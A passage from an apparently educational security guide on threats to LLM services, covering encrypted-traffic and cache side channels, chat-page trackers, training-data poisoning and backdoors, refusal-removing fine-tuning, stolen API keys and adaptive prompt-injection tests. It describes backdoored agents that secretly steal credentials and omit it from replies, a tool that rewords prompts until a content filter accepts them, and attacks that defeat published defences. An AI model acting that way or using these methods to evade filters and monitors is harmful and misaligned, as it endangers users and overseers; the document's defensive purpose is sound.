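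Recovering a long passage is much stronger evidence of membership than low perplexity. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce hundreds of words of a particular novel by chance.

### Reading encrypted answers by their size

Chat services encrypt their traffic, but the usual encryption hides only what a message says and not how long it is:

encrypted size = text size + a constant

This matters because most services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the constant is 100 bytes and the answer includes "I have an itchy rash". Someone watching the network sees packets of 101, 105, 103, 106 and 105 bytes. Subtracting 100 gives the length of each token, including any space before it. The observer could be on the same café wifi or work for the internet provider.

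Many different sentences can have the same token lengths. For example, there are almost 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed down the possibilities by training a language model to turn sequences of lengths into sentences. They trained it on GPT-4's answers, which often use stock phrases, and gave it each guessed sentence as context for the next.

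The attack worked best on the first sentence or so of an answer. Weiss and colleagues closely reconstructed 27 per cent of these openings and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. For whole answers, the figures were 9 and 38 per cent. They counted a topic as inferred if the guess and the original had a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is a fairly loose standard. The topic-inference rate for openings fell to 28 per cent on subjects outside the training set, and was 18 per cent on real traffic from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

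In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tried only to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

They scored the attack by precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic), averaged over different levels of recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flagged). Guessing would score about 50 per cent. In their table, the attack scored above 98 per cent on 12 of the 28 models, although the text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71 per cent, on an Amazon model.

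McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, the classifier could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile, because a single false alarm among all 11,716 unrelated questions would have cut the projected precision to 19 per cent or less. They advise interpreting it conservatively, but they found that more training data made the attack stronger, and a government or internet provider could collect far more than they did.

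Timing can reveal information even if sizes don't. Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that techniques for speeding up a model make its pace depend on the text. In one, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, so predictable text arrives faster.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used sizes and timing to sort prompts into six categories, such as coding and summarising, with 77 per cent accuracy. They ran small open models on their own server and used only 60 different prompts. The result therefore shows that the leak persists in ordinary streaming, but not how well commercial defences work.

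### Padding, batching and fake packets

The table shows how three defences affected the Whisper Leak attack's score on GPT-4o mini, where they worked relatively poorly.

| Defence | Score before → after | Main cost | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5 → 92.9% | More data to send | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2 → 94.8% | Answers appear in jumps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in groups |
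| Insert fake packets | 98.1 → 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic | No provider named |

McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably makes the current attack impractical, although none of these defences looks impressive here. Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested, but a provider can't assume this will work for its own model. Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 91 per cent against it.

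Sending the complete answer at once hides the individual token lengths but not the total length. It also means that if an answer takes ten seconds to write, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. A service could offer complete-answer delivery as an option for medical or legal questions.

Most vendors that Weiss and colleagues contacted in February 2024 fixed the token-length leak within a month, but four, including Anthropic and Perplexity, had not replied after six weeks. After the Whisper Leak disclosure, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never answered. Customers can test a service by recording their own encrypted traffic and checking whether packet sizes still follow token lengths.

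### Shared prompt caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so providers cache the results of processing them and reuse those results when another prompt starts with the same tokens, which makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guessed text and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

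*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. The researchers compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported a cache only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. A full test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

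Tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as OpenAI's documentation said.

An attacker can use this leak more easily to confirm a guess than to recover an unknown text. For example, a company could check whether anyone had submitted a particular long contract. Gu and colleagues could not recover prompts token by token because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. Each guess also entered the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements. Detection was also unreliable for short prompts.

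Separate caches for each customer stop the leak between customers. They should slow responses only slightly, because different customers rarely send the same long text. At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after Gu and colleagues contacted them. A provider that wants to keep a shared cache can delay fast responses so they look slow, which still saves computing but makes customers wait. According to *Mirage* (2026), delaying only the first token isn't enough, because the model keeps generating text during the delay. It therefore delays the entire stream, but only for traffic that resembles an attack.

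Giving each account a separate cache can fail to protect customers who go through a reseller or gateway. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept different accounts' caches apart. But the gateway OpenRouter sent its users' requests through its own accounts, so each provider treated those users as one customer. One OpenRouter user could detect another's prompts at all three providers. At Groq, the user didn't even need to measure response times, because the API reported how many tokens had come from the cache.

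Users who supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter were protected. Fahey reported the problem in November 2025, and OpenRouter acknowledged it but did not reply after receiving access to the code. Fahey tested only one model per provider and did not carry out the token-by-token recovery the paper describes as possible. Customers of any gateway can repeat the test with two accounts of their own.

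### Trackers on the chat page

Some providers themselves send parts of private conversations to outsiders. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot services, including some for health and legal questions. On 21 websites, advertising or analytics software from other companies received the titles of conversations, and on nine it received users' exact prompts. Many websites also passed on email addresses, which can link a conversation to a person.

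Outside trackers can leak conversations despite padding and separate caches, because the trackers run on the page where the user types. A provider can test for this by entering a made-up phrase on its own site and searching the browser's outgoing traffic for it. The simplest remedy is to remove outside trackers from pages that display conversations, though the provider then loses some data about how people use the site.

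## Screening data accepted for training and fine-tuning

A service that trains on other people's text may leak it, and the people who write that text can also use it to change the model, an attack called data poisoning. Unlike an adversarial example or a jailbreak, data poisoning changes the model's parameters, so the damage can reach every user and lasts until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

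Suppose the film-review site trains its simple sentiment classifier on visitors' reviews and star ratings, and calculates each word's weight as

weight = ln(favourable reviews containing the word / unfavourable reviews containing it)

If "superb" appears in 74 favourable reviews and 10 unfavourable ones, its weight is about 2.0. If an attacker then posts 64 one-star reviews containing "superb", both counts are 74 and the weight falls to zero. The score of the sentence "A superb performance saved a dull script" drops from 0.9 to −1.1, so its label becomes "negative". Checking the sentence for misspellings or hidden characters would not detect the attack, because nobody altered the sentence.

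### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so it was supposed to learn from whatever the public sent it. Within hours Tay was repeating users' offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

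A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the abuse. He wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent, and that it had to develop such bots cautiously, step by step.

Tay is a less clear case of data poisoning. The BBC's Dave Lee noted in *Tay* that Microsoft did not explain exactly what the vulnerability was. Some of Tay's tweets may only have repeated users' words, which requires no change to a model's parameters. Either way, if a bot learns from public messages as they arrive, its owner has no time to examine them before they take effect.

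### Backdoors and the 250-document study

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training documents that link the trigger to the behaviour.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This would make large models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the assumption was wrong for at least one kind of backdoor. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters,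 adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. They tested a harmless behaviour, in which the model was supposed to write gibberish when given the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that data would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, which may be why adding more of them weakened the attack so little.

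Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass refusals. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. A real attacker would also have to get the 250 documents into a developer's dataset, which Anthropic considers harder than writing them.

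A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. Its trigger was ordinary text in a file path, so the victim's own computer could supply it. The backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts in a 4-billion-parameter model, and on 13.1 per cent in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the backdoor worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts, even in the larger model.

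These results required about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250-document study. But the attack occasionally worked on the largest model even with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the earlier study's amount. A few hundred documents might therefore be enough to create a harmful backdoor, although neither study shows that it would be reliable.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the kind of training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to create agents that stole users' credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750. Developers shouldn't treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit.

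### Why a fine-tuning API is a separate risk

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some providers sell this through an API, where the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model for the customer to query. Because the provider trains the copy on exactly what the customer uploads, an attacker doesn't need to get text into a web-scale dataset. Other customers keep the original model. The danger is that the attacker gets a capable model that seldom refuses, and no longer needs a jailbreak for each request.

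Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20. On 330 harmful requests covering a wide range of subjects, the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains that the examples removed the model's safeguards broadly and exposed harmful behaviours it had already learned, and probably didn't teach it new ones.

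Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. Qi and colleagues used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, to represent an honest customer's data. They suggest that fine-tuning may partly undo the model's safety training, or that training the model to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's service as it stood in April 2026. Four models answered between 55 and 82 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, which cost under $2 per model. The table shows three of them below the results from 2023.

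| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3 → 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 → 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10 harmless examples | 11.9 → 59.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 harmless examples | 6.6 → 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 10 harmless examples | 5.9 → 81.7% |

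Yoon and colleagues used a 300-request version of Qi and colleagues' test set but a different judge model, so the table doesn't show whether newer models are more or less vulnerable than older ones.

An honest customer could cause the same damage by accident. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 8B to reduce needless refusals. The share of safe requests it refused fell from 8.8 to 0.4 per cent, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 11.3 to 87.3 per cent.

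*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could easily remove refusals from models sold by several major providers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples still made refusals collapse in newer open models, including one with 14 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested removing selected parameters before fine-tuning on harmless data as a possible remedy. This lowered harmfulness scores after fine-tuning by 88 per cent for the smallest of three models, but by only 32 per cent for the largest.

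OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026, and inactive ones lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the notice. Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, so a fine-tuned model with weakened refusals could stay in service after January.

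### Checking the data, the model and the customer

**Recording where data came from** should start before any training. For each document or example, the team notes the source, the date and the person or account that supplied it. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the team can find everything else that came from it. The team can also limit how much any one source contributes, though a group of users acting together can stay under a limit on each account. The record doesn't show whether the text is harmful, and an attacker can change pages on a respected site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens.

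**Filtering** removes suspicious text before the model learns from it. A perplexity filter would probably catch documents full of gibberish, but not poisoned documents written in ordinary prose. A filter that catches 95 per cent of poisoned documents makes an attack harder but not impossible, since an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to place about 5,000. False positives matter little when a developer filters web pages, because losing 1 per cent of the good ones leaves plenty, but they matter much more to a customer whose fine-tuning job fails as a result.

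Filters differ greatly in how much harmful data they catch. When Qi and colleagues checked 100 openly harmful examples, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers, while their GPT-4 judge flagged every example. Even a perfect content filter would pass a benign dataset such as Alpaca. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) explain in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that attackers can also disguise harmful data so that each example looks innocent on its own.

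A provider can partly offset the harmful examples the filter misses by adding examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such refusals to 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the original model's 1.8 per cent.

**Testing the model before and after training** can reveal damage that was undetectable in the data. The team should use the same refusal tests and ordinary tasks both times. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 safety categories, and the company blocks any fine-tuned model that fails too often in one of them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how its Azure service checks the data before training and the model afterwards.

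Such checks stop some attacks but can also block legitimate customers. When Yoon and colleagues tried an older attack method on the GPT-4.1 models, OpenAI consistently blocked the fine-tuning jobs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed the safety checks but later failed them with the same settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

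Ordinary tests miss backdoors. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored model that gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3 per cent with it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it or find it in the data.

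Egler and colleagues tested whether an LLM agent could detect harmful fine-tuning jobs by reading the training data and querying the model before and after training. The agent caught 56.2 per cent of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent when it could only run a standard safety benchmark. If 20 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 100 others. The 1 per cent figure is rough because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. Some of those models had accidentally become slightly less safe, so a false alarm could still be worth investigating.

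For agents, a monitor can also check each tool call before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every credential theft and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate calls, with an average delay of about half a second. Every theft used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch thefts that use other commands. At standard settings, the agents' replies never mentioned the theft, so a monitor that read only the replies would have missed it.

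**Limiting who may fine-tune** makes it harder for an attacker to try again after a failed job. A provider can verify customers' identities or require a record of legitimate use. These checks don't stop honest customers from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, and an attacker may still use a stolen account or fine-tune an open model elsewhere.

**Being able to roll back** to an earlier model limits how long the damage lasts. The team should keep the model from before each training job, along with the data and settings used. OpenAI saves copies of the model from a job's last three passes through the data, but if the data is bad, all three may be affected. A customer also depends on the provider to keep the original model available, and OpenAI normally promises only six months' notice before retiring one.

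Rolling back can't undo harm that has already happened, and somebody has to notice the problem first. Rolling back is also much harder if the poison was in the original training data. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents throughout it, so removing them completely would have meant retraining almost from the start. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived it.

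## Protecting accounts, keys and cloud resources

Someone with a stolen API key can run requests at the owner's expense without a jailbreak, a poisoned document or any knowledge of how models work. The provider's gateway checks that the key is valid, not who is sending it. The security company Sysdig coined the name "LLMjacking" for this in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* defines it as illegally obtaining access to an LLM, most often with stolen cloud credentials.

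### From an exposed key to a resold one

Many keys leak by accident, for example when a developer writes a key into a program while testing it and then publishes the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.6 million new keys, passwords and other secrets in changes that developers published on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Secrets for AI services rose by 81 per cent, to 1,275,105. The number of published changes grew by 43 per cent, so developers leaked fewer secrets per change overall, but about a quarter more AI secrets per change. The report counted exposed secrets, not thefts, and some of the keys may already have stopped working.

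Thieves search for keys automatically on GitHub and elsewhere. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and installed a program on their computers that stole their real Claude logins. Another criminal used prompt injection to extract an AI vendor's keys from its automated testing system, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days.

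The thief then has to find out which keys work. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an attack in which intruders took cloud credentials from a website with a known software flaw. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services without running any real prompts. At Amazon, it sent a deliberately invalid request, and the error message showed whether the account could use the model. It also checked whether the account's owner was recording prompts.

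Finally, the thief can use the key or sell access to it. Like some of the transfer stations described earlier, sellers often run a reverse proxy, a server that forwards each customer's request with a stolen key. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) gives the example of Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

### Working out the bill

The owner's daily loss depends on the request rate, the tokens per request and the price per token:

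daily loss = requests per second × 86,400 × (*n*ᵢₙ*p*ᵢₙ + *n*ₒᵤₜ*p*ₒᵤₜ)

where *n* is the number of input or output tokens in a request and *p* the price of each. Brucato gives the 2024 prices for Claude 2 as $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. A request with 2,000 input and 500 output tokens would then cost 2.8 cents. If a reseller's customers sent ten of these a second, the owner would lose $24,192 a day.

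Brucato's own worst-case estimate uses Amazon's limits, which allowed an account to process 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions. At an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, that comes to $46,080 a day. The average assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. If they were all output tokens, the loss would be $69,120 a day.

Some victims have since lost more than that. In November 2026, Google and its incident-response business Mandiant reported that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Some businesses lost as much as $1 million in total, as *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports. These are the worst of the cases Mandiant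 investigated, so a typical theft probably costs much less.

An owner who doesn't pay by the token may take longer to notice a stolen key. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they used $600,000 worth of credits and that nobody realised for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it didn't see a growing bill. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

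### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 describes how one resale business allegedly worked. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company found in late July 2024 that someone was using keys stolen from customers to generate prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. In February 2025 it named four of the alleged members, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

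The group consisted of creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. One tool gave users a page where they could type a description of an image. It sent the request through a reverse proxy that added a stolen key, and reported whether Microsoft's content filter had rejected the description, so users could keep rewording it until the filter accepted it. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Three of the users it found seem to have made nothing that broke its rules, so the group may also have attracted people who just wanted free access.

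Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. In its complaint, however, Microsoft says it doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. The victims could therefore have included customers who had never published a key.

A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and some members began blaming each other. Microsoft presents this as a powerful deterrent, and it may have deterred these people, but Google's 2026 findings show that the trade continued without them.

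### Stolen keys as cover

A thief can also use a stolen key to attack somebody else. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, had stolen AI keys during several break-ins. They used one victim's key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's systems. Any investigation of those attacks would at first have pointed to the key's owner.

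Another attacker, who targeted European political parties and media, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them to hide among the owners' normal requests. A spending alert could easily miss this. If an account normally costs $2,000 a day and the thief adds $50, the bill rises by 2.5 per cent, which might be less than its normal change from one weekday to the next.

### Inputs that make a model work longer

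An attacker without a key can still run up costs through any public chat window or form that passes text to a model. Researchers call inputs designed to use as much computing as possible "sponge examples". The simplest way to use more computing is to make the answer longer, since each token in it takes another round of computing. Rare characters can also increase the computing needed, because a short message made of them may contain many tokens.

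Reasoning models are more exposed because the length of their reasoning traces varies widely. Suppose an ordinary customer question takes 300 tokens of reasoning and a difficult puzzle takes 20,000. At $0.024 per 1,000 tokens, the reasoning costs less than a cent for the question and 48 cents for the puzzle. An attacker who sends one such puzzle a second would cost the operator about $41,000 a day, yet that rate may be too low to trigger a limit on the number of requests.

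The attacker can also put the puzzle in a web page or document that an agent will read. This is a form of prompt injection, but the planted text needn't contain a forbidden request, so refusal training and many injection filters would probably not stop it. If the agent still gives the right answer, the user sees only a delay.

The main defence is to limit tokens instead of requests. An operator can cap the input, the reasoning and the answer separately, and limit how many steps an agent takes. Strict caps cut off legitimate work on hard problems, so it makes sense to base them on the service's own traffic, for example just above what 99.9 per cent of requests use. Testers can adapt the search programs from the earlier sections to look for inputs that produce the most output tokens instead of a wrong label. They should report the highest token count as well as the average.

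Someone with a stolen key can make a service unavailable without any special input. Brucato points out that a thief who uses up an account's quota also locks out its owner.

### Weaknesses in the hosting platform

Companies that train their own models often keep the models and the training data on a cloud platform. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe how X-Force Red, IBM's team of authorised attackers, tested three such platforms. The team assumed in each test that the attacker already had a legitimate user's credentials.

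| Platform | Where the credentials came from | What the attacker downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist tricked into approving a login | Models |
| BigML | An API key in public code | Private training data |
| Google Vertex AI | An engineer's computer | Models |

An attacker with an engineer's credentials can download the model instead of copying it through queries, so rounding scores or limiting queries does not prevent this theft. With the right permissions, the attacker can also poison the training data. None of this required a flaw in the platforms, which carried out requests made with valid credentials. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting such misuse and released a tool that lets companies simulate it.

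Model files can also be dangerous, because some formats, including Python's "pickle", can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the model. Hawkins and Thompson cite an attack in which over 100 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, contained hidden code that gave the attacker control of the computer that loaded them.

Code hidden in a model file is especially serious for a company that hosts other people's models. If the company loads two customers' models on one machine, code hidden in one may be able to read the other customer's prompts or change the answers. A host should treat every uploaded model as an untrusted program. It can run each customer's models in a separate sandbox with no shared passwords and no network connection to other customers. Formats that store only numbers keep code out of the model file, but many customers also upload programs to run alongside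 it. The host can test the separation by creating two accounts of its own and uploading to one account a model that tries to read a harmless marker file in the other.

### Defences, from prevention to damage control

The table starts with defences that stop a key from leaking and continues with those that limit what happens afterwards.

| Defence | What it prevents | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
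| Secret scanning | Publishing a key by mistake | Misses unfamiliar kinds of key |
| Short-lived credentials | Using a leaked credential later | More work to set up |
| Narrow permissions | Using other models, regions or data | Developers must ask for access they lack |
| Spending caps | Unlimited losses | Can stop the owner's own service |
| Logging and alerts | Weeks of unnoticed use | Stored private prompts, false alarms |
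| Isolation of customers' models | Spread from one customer to another | Less sharing of expensive hardware |

Secret scanning works best before code is published. GitHub can block a change that contains a key it recognises, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer AI companies were much more likely to get past this check. Scanning code also doesn't protect keys that malware steals from a computer. An agent that reads untrusted text shouldn't be able to read its own keys. A separate program can add the key after the request leaves the agent's sandbox.

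Short-lived credentials replace a permanent key with a token that expires, perhaps after an hour. At Brucato's worst-case rate, a thief could spend $1,920 in an hour but almost $968,000 in three weeks. Expiry doesn't help if the thief's malware is still on the computer and can steal each new token. Microsoft advises customers to use its login system instead of keys for live services, or at least to replace keys regularly.

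Each account or key should have only the permissions its job requires. The film-review site only needs to use one model in one region, so its key should not allow anyone to download training data or create more keys. Restricting the key to one region would cut Brucato's worst case from $46,080 a day to $11,520. Cloud companies often make customers request access to a model before using it, but Brucato says this only slows attackers slightly because approval usually comes quickly.

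A daily spending cap must stop requests automatically, because an email alert may go unread all weekend. Giving each key its own cap prevents a thief who steals one key from using up a shared limit and blocking requests made with the others. If a key's busiest normal day costs $500, a cap of $1,000 a day leaves some room for growth and limits the loss from three weeks of theft to $21,000.

Logging shows what a thief did with the key. Amazon's standard log recorded that someone had called a model but left out the prompt and the answer, which the owner had to record separately. Recording prompts might also discourage some thieves, because the reverse proxy in Brucato's case was designed to avoid Amazon keys with prompt logging switched on. The recorded prompts may contain customers' secrets, so they need protection too.

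Alerts should cover an account's first request to a model or region, changes to the logging settings, and invalid requests like those the thieves used for testing. A developer's typo can also produce an invalid request, so a single error probably deserves a quick look, but the same error in several regions within a minute is a good reason to suspend the key.

### After a key leaks

The owner of an exposed key should revoke it immediately, even if this interrupts the service. Deleting the file that exposed it isn't enough, because someone may already have a copy. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, made this mistake in May 2026. They accidentally published a master key and removed the file, but left the key working. In October an attacker used it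 to gain control of LiteLLM's code and release a version that stole users' credentials.

That version was available for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A company that waits until the next working day to revoke a key may therefore be too late.

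Next, the owner has to find out how the key leaked. If malware on a computer took it, a replacement key stored there will leak too, so the owner should clean or replace the computer first. LiteLLM told affected users to change every password and key accessible from the computer, not just those for AI services.

The thief may also have created other ways into the account. Anthropic found criminals making new keys and logins inside victims' accounts to keep access after the original key stopped working. The owner should compare the current list of users, keys and permissions with one from before the leak, and remove any that nobody can explain.

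The owner can then use the logs to see what the thief did. The owner should save the logs before they expire and give the provider the times and network addresses of the suspicious requests, which may help dispute the charges and warn other victims. If the key gave access to training data or models, the owner should check whether any were downloaded or changed, and restore an earlier copy of anything altered.

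A team can rehearse its response to a leaked key by using a decoy key that has no permissions. Someone puts the decoy in a private code repository without telling the people on duty, then measures how long they take to notice it, revoke it and list everything it could have reached.

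## Judging whether the defences are sufficient

Suppose a vendor says its email assistant is robust because it blocked all 300 prompt injections in a test. A reviewer needs to know who wrote the injections, what they knew about the defences, how many attempts they had, what counted as a successful attack, and how much ordinary work the assistant still completed. If the testers copied the injections from an old public list, the result is weak evidence of robustness.

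The same questions apply to the reported drops in the theft of reasoning traces. For certified robustness, the questions about the attacker don't apply, but the one about legitimate users does.

### Why a fixed test set flatters a defence

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written in advance. It takes little effort to run and can show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. But developers often use the same published attacks to design or train a defence, so a good score may only show that the defence works against those attacks.

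An adaptive attacker tailors an attack to the defence and revises it after seeing the results. This can make attacks much more successful. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test in which CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new injections for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best new injection succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks the testers had not used when writing it, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack.

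The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences for a small open model. The average was 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones.

### Twelve published defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

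The table shows some of the prompt injection results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack was a standard template from the AgentDojo benchmark. In the adaptive attack, an LLM rewrote the injection up to 800 times, using feedback from earlier attempts.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
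| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Marking text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

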